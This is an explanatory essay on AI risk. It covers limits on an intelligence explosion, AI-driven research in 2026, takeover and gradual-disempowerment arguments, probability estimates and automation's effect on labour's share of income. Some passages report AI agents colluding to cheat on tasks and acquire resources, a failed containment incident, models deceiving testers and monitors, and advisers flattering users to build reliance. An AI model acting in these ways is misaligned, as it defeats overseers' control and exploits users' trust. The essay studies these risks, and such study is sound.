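In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that we have little reason to expect growth of this kind to last. A well-known model from 1960 fitted the history of world population and predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026, but growth slowed long before then.

Thorstad's main reason is that good ideas become harder to find, because researchers usually make the easy discoveries first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved over 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, but in the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Computer chips improved at a steady rate between 1971 and 2014 only because companies spent vastly more on research as its productivity fell eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems themselves.

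He also expects bottlenecks. If nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest doesn't change, the whole process is only ten times faster. Someone still has to mine materials, build factories and generate electricity, and one slow step is enough to delay the rest.

A further objection is that huge increases in computing power have brought only modest gains in performance. For example, computing power for chess programs has grown exponentially, while their Elo ratings, the standard measure of a player's strength, have risen at a roughly constant rate. Ord shows that this is weak evidence because the Elo scale is logarithmic, so a steady rise in a program's rating means an exponential rise in its odds of beating a fixed opponent. Whether chess programs have improved linearly or exponentially depends on the scale we choose, and there is no agreed scale for intelligence.

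*Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to Thorstad co-written by Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, separates strong and weak versions of the singularity hypothesis. Thorstad attacks a strong version, in which machines soon exceed people by several orders of magnitude. The weak version, which predicts a shorter or slower burst of rapid progress, is easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. This is a good reply because even if diminishing returns stop a system from becoming a thousand times as capable as people, a much smaller lead could be enough to overpower them.

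In a discussion of that paper, a critic objected that identical copies of an AI researcher would share blind spots, so a thousand copies would be worth much less than a thousand different people. The author answered that copies of one outstanding engineer could retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a company that kept hiring would run out of outstanding people. Both points seem right, and the first is a reason for λ to be lower while the second is a reason for it to be higher.

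### AI research in 2026

Companies now publish figures on how much AI contributes to its own development. Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, 2026). At OpenAI, agents did 3.1 working days of labour in August for every day a human researcher worked.

AI systems have achieved striking results on some well-defined research tasks. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI system. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. In another experiment, AI agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two people working for about a week closed 23 per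 cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while the agents closed 97 per cent. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Overall research progress has sped up much less than coding. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company did not think AI had doubled the speed of its research. Such a difference would be expected if Thorstad is right about bottlenecks. If half the work of research became eight times as fast and the other half did not change, research as a whole would go about 1.8 times as fast.

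The remaining bottlenecks include computing power, human review and judgement about what to try. When agents at OpenAI succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human had to intervene at least once in more than half of them, and the agents did very little high-level planning. Anthropic also finds that Claude is much weaker at choosing goals than at reaching them. It tested Claude at 129 moments chosen because a researcher had taken a wrong turn, which favours the model. Mythos Preview proposed a better next step in 64 per cent of them, up from 51 per cent for the best model five months earlier. The improvement suggests that the bottleneck in judgement may not last.

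People also disagree about how close the companies are to substantially accelerating AI progress. In a March 2026 poll, the typical Anthropic researcher estimated that Mythos Preview quadrupled their output, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would require a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the threshold much lower, at researchers working about five times as fast. If that is right, either a doubling is near or the researchers overestimated their gains.

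Diminishing returns are harder to test because companies have also been spending more on computing power. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before, which is evidence against a general slowdown. But the acceleration began around April 2024, when AI did little AI research, and roughly coincided with new models trained to reason through problems before answering. The new training method probably explains the acceleration better than feedback from AI improving AI does.

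AI speeds up AI research, but so far nobody has shown that each gain produces another as large. The clearest sign of this would be progress that kept accelerating while the number of chips and human researchers stayed fixed. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60 per cent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Even a model that did this would not guarantee an intelligence explosion, since the successor might be only slightly better.

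### Human strength is collective

Even without an intelligence explosion, a system might be somewhat more intelligent than any person, but Grace doubts that this would give it much power. She compares a Stone Age genius, who might spend all day getting a pot of water, with an average person today, who can order drinks from the other side of the world. The modern person's advantage comes from other people's discoveries and from living in a society that can use them. Similarly, the atomic bomb took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though they included John von Neumann, a famously brilliant mathematician. Grace therefore wouldn't expect one system slightly cleverer than von Neumann to do what those hundred thousand people did.

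Intelligence does not bring much control within human societies. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. Money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty also matter, and people could deny machines all of these. If an AI system's owners keep what it earns, its work increases their power rather than its own.

This is a strong argument against a sudden takeover by one moderately superhuman system, but it is much weaker against a large population of systems, because a million copies that share what they learn are more like a society than a lone genius. Grace thinks AI would probably be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating. She says the outcome depends on how much thinking AI systems do in total and how much of it serves their own goals.

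Grace also argues that we should compare AI agents with people who have AI tools, not with people working alone. If a tool can predict markets or find software flaws as well as an agent can, the agent's advantage may be small, especially in large and important tasks where a person has time to use the tool carefully. People also have reason to prefer tools to agents where trust matters. But in 2026 many researchers chose to delegate to agents, and some of the tools people use to check agents are themselves AI models. If the checker and the agent are copies of the same model, the check may be less independent than it seems.

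Many goals would not justify an attempt at conquest. Grace wants romance, and controlling the universe might help, but trying to gain that control would be an extremely inefficient way to find a partner. A superintelligent system that wanted to increase Amazon's market share within the law might sell people far too much, yet killing them might never be its best option. She acknowledges that conquest would probably be easier for such a system than for her. Her argument therefore holds only while conquest remains difficult, which depends partly on how much people have already automated.

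Her last comparison is with corporations, which pursue goals, can do things no individual can, and care imperfectly about human welfare. They cause serious problems but have not ended humanity, so those features alone are not enough to show that disaster will follow. One possible explanation is that corporations depend on people. Employees can refuse orders or report crimes, and a company that killed its customers would have no sales. A fully automated company would have no human employees and might eventually not need human customers.

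### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the world. Inventing a method, building useful products from it and getting organisations to adopt them are separate steps, each with its own delays. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and ways of working.

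Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. They argue that people became powerful through technology rather than better brains, and that AI is one more technology people can use. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. They expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI, through methods such as audits, strict limits on access, and automatic cut-offs like electrical fuses.

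Slow adoption gives people time to discover faults, and hospitals and electricity companies have good reasons to be slow. AI companies are less cautious with their own products. In January 2026 the median OpenAI researcher made only modest use of coding agents, but by mid-August was using more than $600 worth of computing a day. An intelligence explosion would begin in a few companies like this one, and it would not depend on the rest of the economy until a system needed factories, robots or weapons.

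The proposed controls are sensible, and most do not require solving the problem of giving AI good values. But they have to work in practice, and in several of the 2026 incidents, testers wrongly believed they had cut off a model's internet access.

### Would rival systems check one another?

Many companies and countries are developing AI, so any system that sought control might have to defeat others of similar ability. Systems that served people faithfully could detect an attack and help to stop it. Even a system with a large lead might not succeed. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect submarines and missiles even from a superintelligent attacker.

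How much a developer gains from a lead over its rival depends on how quickly capabilities grow. If they double every year, a developer three months ahead has systems about 19 per cent more capable than its rival's. If they double every month, its systems are eight times as capable. Ord therefore expects self-improving AI to make it more likely that one project will win outright.

Rival systems might also collude. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) point to the agents that organised themselves at OpenAI in 2026 to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. Nearly all of those agents were copies of one model, so the episode is weak evidence about whether systems from competing companies would cooperate. It is better evidence about how well AI systems monitor each other, since investigators found no agent that had warned a human.

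Competition among AI systems might fail to protect people even if the systems did not collude. European states were rivals in the late nineteenth century and still divided almost all of Africa among themselves. Their rivalry prevented any one of them from taking the whole continent, but Africans still lost control of most of it. AI systems competing for land, energy and computing power could similarly leave people with less of each.

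The number of rival AI systems therefore matters less than whether some of them reliably side with people. If every developer trains its systems in similar ways, those systems may all have the same fault.

### What would have to fail

The failure-mode analysis by Sienicki and Sienicki treats each disaster as the failure of a series of barriers, and requires separate evidence that each one would fail. In this analysis, a system acting on its own would normally have to get past alignment (training it to have acceptable goals), evaluation, containment, governance and human intervention. People would then have to be unable to preserve or recover what was threatened. How much this last barrier includes depends on the outcome.

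| Outcome | What else must happen |
|---|---|
| Human extinction | Harm reaches every population, and no group survives or adapts |
| Irreversible collapse | Some people may survive, but they can never rebuild a viable civilisation |
| Permanent disempowerment | People lose their influence and every realistic means of regaining it, perhaps without any disaster |

In the July incident, alignment and containment both failed. Intervention came late but worked. The damage was far too small to put recovery in doubt.

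A long series of barriers is reassuring only if they fail for different reasons. If five barriers each fail one time in ten and the failures are independent, all five fail together one time in 100,000. If one cause can defeat all of them, such as a system that deceives its testers, its monitors and the officials who rely on them, the chance of all five failing could be close to one in ten. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both prevention and recovery, so losing them would weaken several barriers at once.

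Their analysis also doesn't assume that the system is superintelligent. A less capable system could cause great harm if people gave it a role in enough important decisions. Extinction is still by far the hardest outcome to bring about, but humanity could be disempowered even if some people survived.

### Estimates of the probability

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there are no past cases from which to calculate the risk. People have instead estimated it by multiplying the probabilities of separate steps, surveying experts, or stating a personal judgement.

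In 2021, Carlsmith gave the six steps in his argument probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 per cent, which multiply to about 5 per cent. By 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

AI Impacts, the research group that Grace co-founded, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The median answer was a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another group of respondents gave a median of 10 per cent when the question specified that people's inability to control AI would be the cause. The second question covers fewer ways for disaster to happen, so its median should have been no higher. The fact that it was higher suggests that many respondents did not have precise views. Rendall and colleagues report that the same survey's forecast was a 50 per cent chance of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks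 by 2047, and that forecasts of this date have moved much earlier in recent years.

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (October 2026), Irving puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 per cent, though he does not claim that the number is precise. Later that month Alex Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorem, put the chance that AI would kill humanity within ten years at one in three, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity*. Turner added that the outcome depends on what people do next.

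| Source | Outcome | Method | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Catastrophic disempowerment by 2070 | Six steps multiplied | About 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | Median of a survey | 5% or 10% |
| Irving, 2026 | Everyone dies | Personal judgement | About 50% |
| Turner, 2026 | AI kills humanity within ten years | Personal judgement | About 33% |

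These estimates cover different outcomes. Carlsmith counts disempowerment that leaves people alive, whereas Irving and Turner predict deaths, so the gap between their numbers and his is even larger than it looks. Carlsmith and the survey respondents also answered earlier, before AI agents could do long tasks or had attacked real companies.

Multiplying probabilities also magnifies small disagreements about each step. Someone who gave each of Carlsmith's six steps a 90 per cent chance would arrive at 53 per cent, close to Irving's figure. The result can be too low if people forget that the steps share causes or leave out other routes to the same outcome, and too high if they omit a step where the danger might end.

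The deepest disagreement is about what happens by default. Yudkowsky and Soares think that building superintelligence with present methods would normally end in disaster, so they ask what could prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor ask what could make AI an exception to the pattern of earlier technologies, because they expect it to spread as those did, with people correcting its faults as they appear. The evidence from 2026 does not settle this, because it concerns systems that people could still switch off. Irving doubts that such disputes will end before it is too late to change course, and argues for pausing AI development now.

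## Could people lose control by coming to depend on machines?

People could also lose control without any AI system trying to take it. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) quotes a passage describing how this might happen. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He learned only afterward that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning.

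Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people can. A tiny elite might then keep control of the machines and have no further need of anyone else. Otherwise the machines would make the decisions themselves. He expects people to come to depend on machines without deliberately handing over power, and without machines seizing it. People would let machines make one decision after another because the results are better, while society grows more complicated, until nobody can make the decisions that keep it running. People could not then turn the machines off, because doing so "would amount to suicide".

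People in this situation would need what the machines produced but no longer know how to produce it themselves. Cities already depend on electricity, but engineers understand the grid and can repair it.

Joy asked the computer designer Danny Hillis about Kurzweil's forecast that people would merge with robots. Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. He seemed at peace with this, but Joy was not. The drift into dependence on machines that Kaczynski described would also happen through people getting used to each change. Kaczynski does not explain why people who disliked the direction could not stop partway.

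### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people to run. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also influence them just by being needed, which is easy to overlook because every society so far has needed people.

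People can buy a cup of coffee because others are paid to grow, ship and make it, and because they earn money from their own work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and payments for labour have stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. Firms therefore have to attract workers and sell things that people want. If AI systems did most of the work, people would have less to spend unless they received income in some other way, and more of the economy could go towards supplying the AI systems.

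Earlier machines took over only narrow tasks, so people kept control. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person still has to decide what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over much of that judgement too. Like Hendrycks, they expect competition to disadvantage firms that insist on close human oversight. Employers must also pay minimum wages and payroll taxes for people but not for software. Students and employers have little reason to invest in skills that may soon be automated, so fewer people can do the job by the time the machine arrives.

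Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The sociologist Charles Tilly, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, argued that this need helped make states more responsive. A government that wanted educated workers and motivated soldiers had reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. Governments that live mainly on oil revenue can more easily ignore their citizens, and taxes on AI profits could put many other governments in the same position.

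Oil does not always have this effect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so established institutions can survive when a government becomes less dependent on taxpayers. But Norway still needs its citizens to work, run its ministries and serve in its army, and a highly automated state might not need them for any of these.

The army and police matter most when other checks on a government fail. Soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their friends and relatives, but automated forces would not, and automated surveillance could help to stop a protest before it started. Citizens might still be able to vote but have no way to make a government respect the result.

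Culture also depends on people, because ideas and customs have needed human followers to survive. The most destructive ones therefore tended to die out with the communities that adopted them. AI systems can now write stories, recommend them and discuss them with readers. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. The character did little harm, but it spread partly because language models reproduced it easily.

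The argument about culture seems weaker than the one about states, because most of what AI systems write still needs human readers. But people do not always choose what is good for them, and AI systems could find what holds their attention much faster than people could learn to resist it.

### How losses in one area affect the others

A government could tax automated firms and give the money to people who lost their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this would protect incomes by making people more dependent on the government, just as the government came to depend less on them. Similarly, a state that controlled AI-made news to protect voters would gain power over what voters heard about the state. Each remedy relies on one institution to make up for the failure of another, and works only if that institution still answers to people.

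Companies could also use their profits to influence politics and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. Success would bring them more profit and therefore more influence.

People could lose control this way without any conspiracy, even if every AI system involved did exactly what its user asked. A company automates to keep its customers, an army automates because a rival might, and a lonely person talks to a chatbot because it is always patient. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this.

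People might lose their influence and still live well. In a worse case, AI firms would outbid them for land and energy until many could not afford necessities. The researcher Andrew Critch, quoted in *Gradual Disempowerment*, estimates a 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually give up control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. That figure is his personal judgement, and a separate argument is needed to show that people would die as a result of losing influence. A very productive economy could feed everyone at little cost, but only if someone with power wanted that to happen.

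### An adviser that people stop questioning

Oberman models dependence in a single person. People may ignore an AI system's advice less and less, even though they always can, so a system that can only give advice may be less safe than it seems. In his example, a driver at first checks an assistant's directions but stops because they are usually right. A year later, the driver could not find the way without them.

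In the model, reliance, written ε, is the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. It changes after each message:

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly the message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. The adviser's reward is the user's approval. Oberman assumes approval rises with reliance, because a user who trusts the adviser questions its answers less. In each round the adviser can give the most helpful answer, which builds no reliance, or a slightly less helpful one that does, for example by flattering the user.

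Suppose the second kind of message lowers approval by 0.1 now and, if the user does not yet rely on the adviser, raises it by 0.01 in every later round. Suppose also that reliance does not fade and that the adviser values each round 5 per cent less than the one before. If the system forgets the user after 15 rounds, building reliance in the first round brings later approval worth about 0.097, which is less than the 0.1 lost. With 16 rounds, the later approval is worth about 0.102, which is more than the loss. The extra round changes the adviser's best policy, even though its abilities and reward stay the same.

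If the relationship never ends, the result depends on how much the adviser values the future:

| Value of each round relative to the one before | Rounds spent building reliance | Final reliance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 0% |
| 95% | 64 | 47% |
| 99% | 229 | 90% |
| 99.9% | 459 | 99% |

A safety test before release would miss this, because reliance starts at zero and no single message does much harm. Oberman shows that permanently capping the adviser's influence would limit how much control the person could lose, and that frequently resetting its memory would remove the reason to build reliance. Neither measure would undo the results of advice already followed, such as selling a house, or restore lost skills, such as a driver's ability to find the way without an assistant.

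The model leaves out people who use advice to make better plans of their own. A driver might guess from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead, and choose a third route. Advice used this way could make people more capable. The model also describes the best policy for an adviser to gain approval, and training might not produce an adviser that finds it.

### Evidence of delegation and lost skill

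For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe risks were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But a service that handled 100 million conversations a day could still have tens of thousands of these cases each day.

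In some conversations, users repeatedly asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner. Claude supplied the exact words, the emojis and how many hours to wait before sending, and the users came back for the next message without learning to write their own. Some people regretted sending such messages, including one who wrote that "it wasn't me".

Moderate and severe cases became more common among user-rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may partly reflect a change in who chose to give ratings. Users approved of the moderate and severe cases more often than of other conversations, which fits Oberman's assumption that approval increases with reliance. A developer that trained its models on approval alone would be rewarding the wrong behaviour, although this finding does not show that any model had learned to make people dependent.

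People can lose a skill without losing control. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but can still go wherever they like using satellite navigation. The skills that matter most for control are those people need to judge whether a machine is serving them well. There is much less evidence about the loss of these skills than about delegation, partly because records of conversations show what people asked for but not what they could have done alone.

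Delegation has gone furthest at the AI companies. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in its stock-market filing that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to its code in September. The company also estimates that Claude leads about a quarter of its AI research and development. Both figures measure Claude's share of the work rather than its authority, since people at Anthropic still decide what to build and can reject what Claude writes. But they have much more to check. If engineers spent the same total time on review as in 2024, they would spend about an eighth as long on each line, because the amount of merged code has risen eightfold.

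Many businesses also rely on the same few suppliers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 per cent of companies' use of language models through programming interfaces. A fault at one of the three could disrupt many firms at once.

### Would faithful assistants protect people?

An AI system that served its user well could warn them of growing dependence and speak for them when they lacked the time or knowledge. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that such systems could represent people in lawmaking. Laws might then reflect what people want more closely than they do now, when representatives have to guess between elections. For example, an assistant could read a thousand-page bill that few citizens can read themselves, and object to any clause that would hurt its user.

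Kulveit and colleagues include AI delegates of this kind among their own proposals, but they argue that serving each user faithfully does not remove the competitive pressure on all of them. An honest delegate might warn a factory owner that automation weakens everyone's political influence, but add that holding back alone would bankrupt the factory and change almost nothing. The owner would be well informed and would automate anyway. Delegates could help more by negotiating agreements for many owners to hold back together, although somebody would still have to enforce them.

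An assistant may also harm people it doesn't serve. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) reports simulations in which an assistant that helped one user reduced a bystander's ability to reach their own goals in 27 to 96 per cent of environments, depending on the conditions. More capable assistants did not always do more harm, and the rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective, so better design could reduce the problem.

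People can also lose influence over a system that serves them well. *Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of spam filters, which removed most junk from people's inboxes but left them unable to influence how the filtering worked or how it might change. Few people mind this with spam, but they would have more reason to mind if they had as little influence over AI systems that decided who got a loan or which news they saw.

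### Voting and turning back

Voters could pass laws to keep people in charge. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting what AI systems may own, and taxing AI revenue to support human work. They expect such laws to delay the problem but not solve it. The more profit a rule prevents, the more companies gain by evading it. And if only some countries adopt the rules, the others may become the most powerful.

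*Reframing AI Loss of Control* adds that influence runs in both directions. Voters constrain a government by threatening to remove it, but a government can also restrict voters, for example by limiting what they may say. AI could make such restrictions much easier to enforce.

Pensioners show that people can keep political influence without being economically useful. They do little paid work and don't serve in armies, yet democratic governments court them because they vote. However, pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and human officials count the votes and carry out the result. Their example is therefore weaker evidence about a country where hardly anyone is needed.

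In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios leave out resistance. He argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes only feedback that makes matters worse, and so describes a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects people to organise, countries to take different paths, and some trends to reverse. People may even react before the technology arrives, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can cause the failure by withdrawing their money.

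There are already signs of such resistance. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that 57 per cent of Americans in a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey opposed building a data centre in their community. Jedlička gives a good reason not to treat the slide as inevitable, and Kulveit and colleagues agree that people can still intervene. But it is easier to organise resistance to a data centre, which burdens nearby residents with noise and electricity costs, than to a useful assistant, because people who delegate too much to it mostly enjoy the results.

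Delegation can also be reversed, at least at first. Sienicki and Sienicki do not count it as permanent disempowerment while people can realistically reverse it. A hospital that began using an AI system to schedule its operations last month could easily go back to its old methods. After twenty years, it might have no staff who had ever made a schedule, and far more operations than anyone could schedule by hand.

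It is therefore easiest to stop depending on an automated system when there seems to be the least reason to do so. A hospital could keep that option open by holding regular drills in which staff work without the system for a day. If the drills became harder every year, managers would be warned of the hospital's growing dependence long before an emergency. But drills cost money, and competitors could save by skipping them.

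People would also keep some leverage as long as AI systems needed them to repair hardware and run power stations. People would have to use that leverage before robots could do those jobs.

### The dispute of November 2026

In late 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies argued about this subject in public. On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The article also quoted the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had told the New York Times in February that people would want AI to take over decisions on which lives and safety depended. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

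Executives at two of Anthropic's rivals had already spoken against handing society over to AI, though they did not name Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept such a "handover". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. He called it "a terrible sales pitch" to offer people a cure for cancer if they had to give up all control and say over what comes next.

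Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea". Altman had also used the phrase "terrible idea" earlier that month, about a gradual handover. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products. Axios stood by its report.

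Amodei distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei thinks giving AI more independence in such tasks is often desirable and would save many lives, but that some uses may need to slow down or stop.

Delegating a task is usefully distinguished from transferring authority because someone who delegates still chooses the task's purpose, can check the result and can give the job to somebody else. A passenger in a self-driving car picks the destination, and a city can ban the car. A transfer of authority would mean, for example, letting an AI system write the traffic laws with nobody able to overrule it. Most of Amodei's earlier remarks concern tasks. His description in a 2024 essay of a possible economy in which AI systems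 distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people comes closer to authority.

All three executives reject deliberately transferring authority to machines, but Kaczynski and Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control without doing so. People could remain formally in charge of each task while losing the knowledge to check the machines' work and the means to do without it. At Anthropic, writing code is a task, but a system that also chose what its successors should be like would have a good deal of authority over the company's future. Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive leading models entirely by itself, and that limits may be needed. The Straits Times noted that he did not say where those limits should be.

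## Who would gain from an economy run by automated systems?

The executives who argued in November 2026 about keeping people in charge all work for companies that would profit if machines did more of the work. Even if a country kept every important decision in human hands, most of its income could go to the owners of a few such companies.

Economists divide a country's income between payments for work and payments to the owners of capital, meaning machines, buildings, software and other things people use to produce goods. The fraction paid for work, called the *labour share*, has usually been the larger part in rich countries. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel note in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that owners have historically received between 20 and 40 per cent of income.

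### How automation moves income from workers to owners

In a simple model, output Y depends on capital K and labour L. Suppose machines can do any job that a person can, so their labour, M, simply adds to human labour:

Y = K^(1/3) × (L + M)^(2/3)

The exponents mean that 1 per cent more capital raises output by about a third of 1 per cent, and 1 per cent more labour raises it by about two thirds. If firms compete for workers, they pay each one what an extra worker would add to output:

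wage = 2/3 × [K/(L + M)]^(1/3)

Payments for human and machine labour then come to two thirds of all income. With no machine workers, people receive all of this, or 67 per cent of income. If machines add nine times the human workforce, people do a tenth of the work and receive a tenth of these payments, or about 7 per cent of all income. The other nine tenths of the payments go to the machines' owners.

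The table sets total income before automation at 100.

| | Before | Machines added, capital fixed | Machines added, ten times the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 464 | 1,000 |
| Wages paid to people | 67 | 31 | 67 |
| Owners' income | 33 | 433 | 933 |
| Labour share | 67% | 7% | 7% |

If capital does not grow, each worker has a tenth as much capital, and wages fall by about 54 per cent. If capital grows tenfold along with the labour supply, wages stay the same. If it grows a hundredfold, wages more than double, but the labour share is still 7 per cent. People can therefore get richer while their share of income falls sharply. Nobody in this example is unemployed, and no company has a monopoly.

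The gains are large enough to compensate the losers. With capital fixed, workers lose 36 and owners gain 400, so a tax of about 8 per cent on owners' income would cover the workers' loss if it did not discourage production. In a 2017 paper on AI and income distribution, Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argued more generally that, under plausible conditions, a government could compensate workers using taxes that do little harm to the economy, even if machines came to dominate human labour. It could tax windfalls, such as a rise in the price of land that machines need, because the landowner did nothing to produce the gain. This depends on a government able and willing to collect such taxes. Without one, Korinek and Stiglitz thought workers could end up worse off and would have good reason to resist the technology.

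### Would people find other work?

Economists who expect wages to hold up mostly reject the assumption that machines will do every job as well as people. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have argued that automation displaces people from some tasks while new technology creates others in which people have the advantage. Tractors eliminated most farm jobs, and the grandchildren of farm workers became nurses, electricians and programmers. This is reassuring only if people are better than machines at enough of the new tasks. Tractors could not do those new jobs, but a general-purpose AI system might learn a new occupation faster than the workers it displaced.

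Wages could also hold up if some valuable services remained scarce. A barber cuts hair no faster than a century ago but earns much more, because other industries have become more productive and barbershops must compete with them for workers. Economists call this the Baumol effect. Trammell and Patel accept that if producing some important goods still required people, demand for labour would soar and labour's share of income might even rise.

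Some services, such as those of a priest or a live musician, may need people only because customers prefer them. If people spent a fifth of all income on such services, and most of that money went to those who provided them, the labour share could not fall far below 20 per cent. The labour share would then depend on customers' tastes, which are hard to predict. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, whose author makes his living by writing, describes a large potential market for content but allows that this may be wishful thinking.

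The economist Brian Albrecht doubts that the labour share will approach zero. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) describes two ways it could happen. The first is that machines replace people perfectly in every task, as in the example above. The second is that capital keeps growing without limit, which requires the return on each new machine to stay above what investors demand, however many machines already exist.

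Albrecht thinks investors might demand a high return. They want perhaps 3 per cent a year for waiting, and they also have to recover the value their machines lose. He suggests this loss could be 30 per cent a year, because AI chips lose value quickly as better ones appear. New machines would then have to keep returning 33 per cent a year. If returns fell below that, capital would stop growing, perhaps when its owners received 70 or 80 per cent of income.

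This is a good argument against assuming a labour share of zero, but a fall from 67 per cent to 20 or 30 would still transform most people's lives. The point about obsolescence is also weaker than it looks. Chips lose value largely because the same money buys better ones, so an investor who replaces them gets more computing power for each dollar. The total work machines can do could keep growing even if each one quickly became worthless.

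### Inherited capital

Owning a lot of something makes a person rich only if it produces a lot of income. Trammell and Patel point out that two companies produce 60 to 80 per cent of America's carrots, which hardly affects inequality because carrots are a tiny part of the economy. If capital produced nearly all income, however, its ownership would determine almost everyone's economic position.

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Many economists replied that this process had corrected itself in the past, because capital needed workers to use it. As capital accumulated, extra capital earned less and workers earned more, just as a third hammer is of little use to a worker with two hands. Trammell and Patel agree with these critics about the past but expect advanced robots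 to end this correction, since robots could use the extra capital in place of workers.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest ever recorded for a country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

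People hold different assets. Poorer Americans have much of their wealth in their homes, and a cheap house contributes nothing to making robots or chips. Company shares should gain much more from automation, but share ownership is very unequal, with a Gini coefficient well over 0.9, and 42 per cent of Americans owned no shares in 2022.

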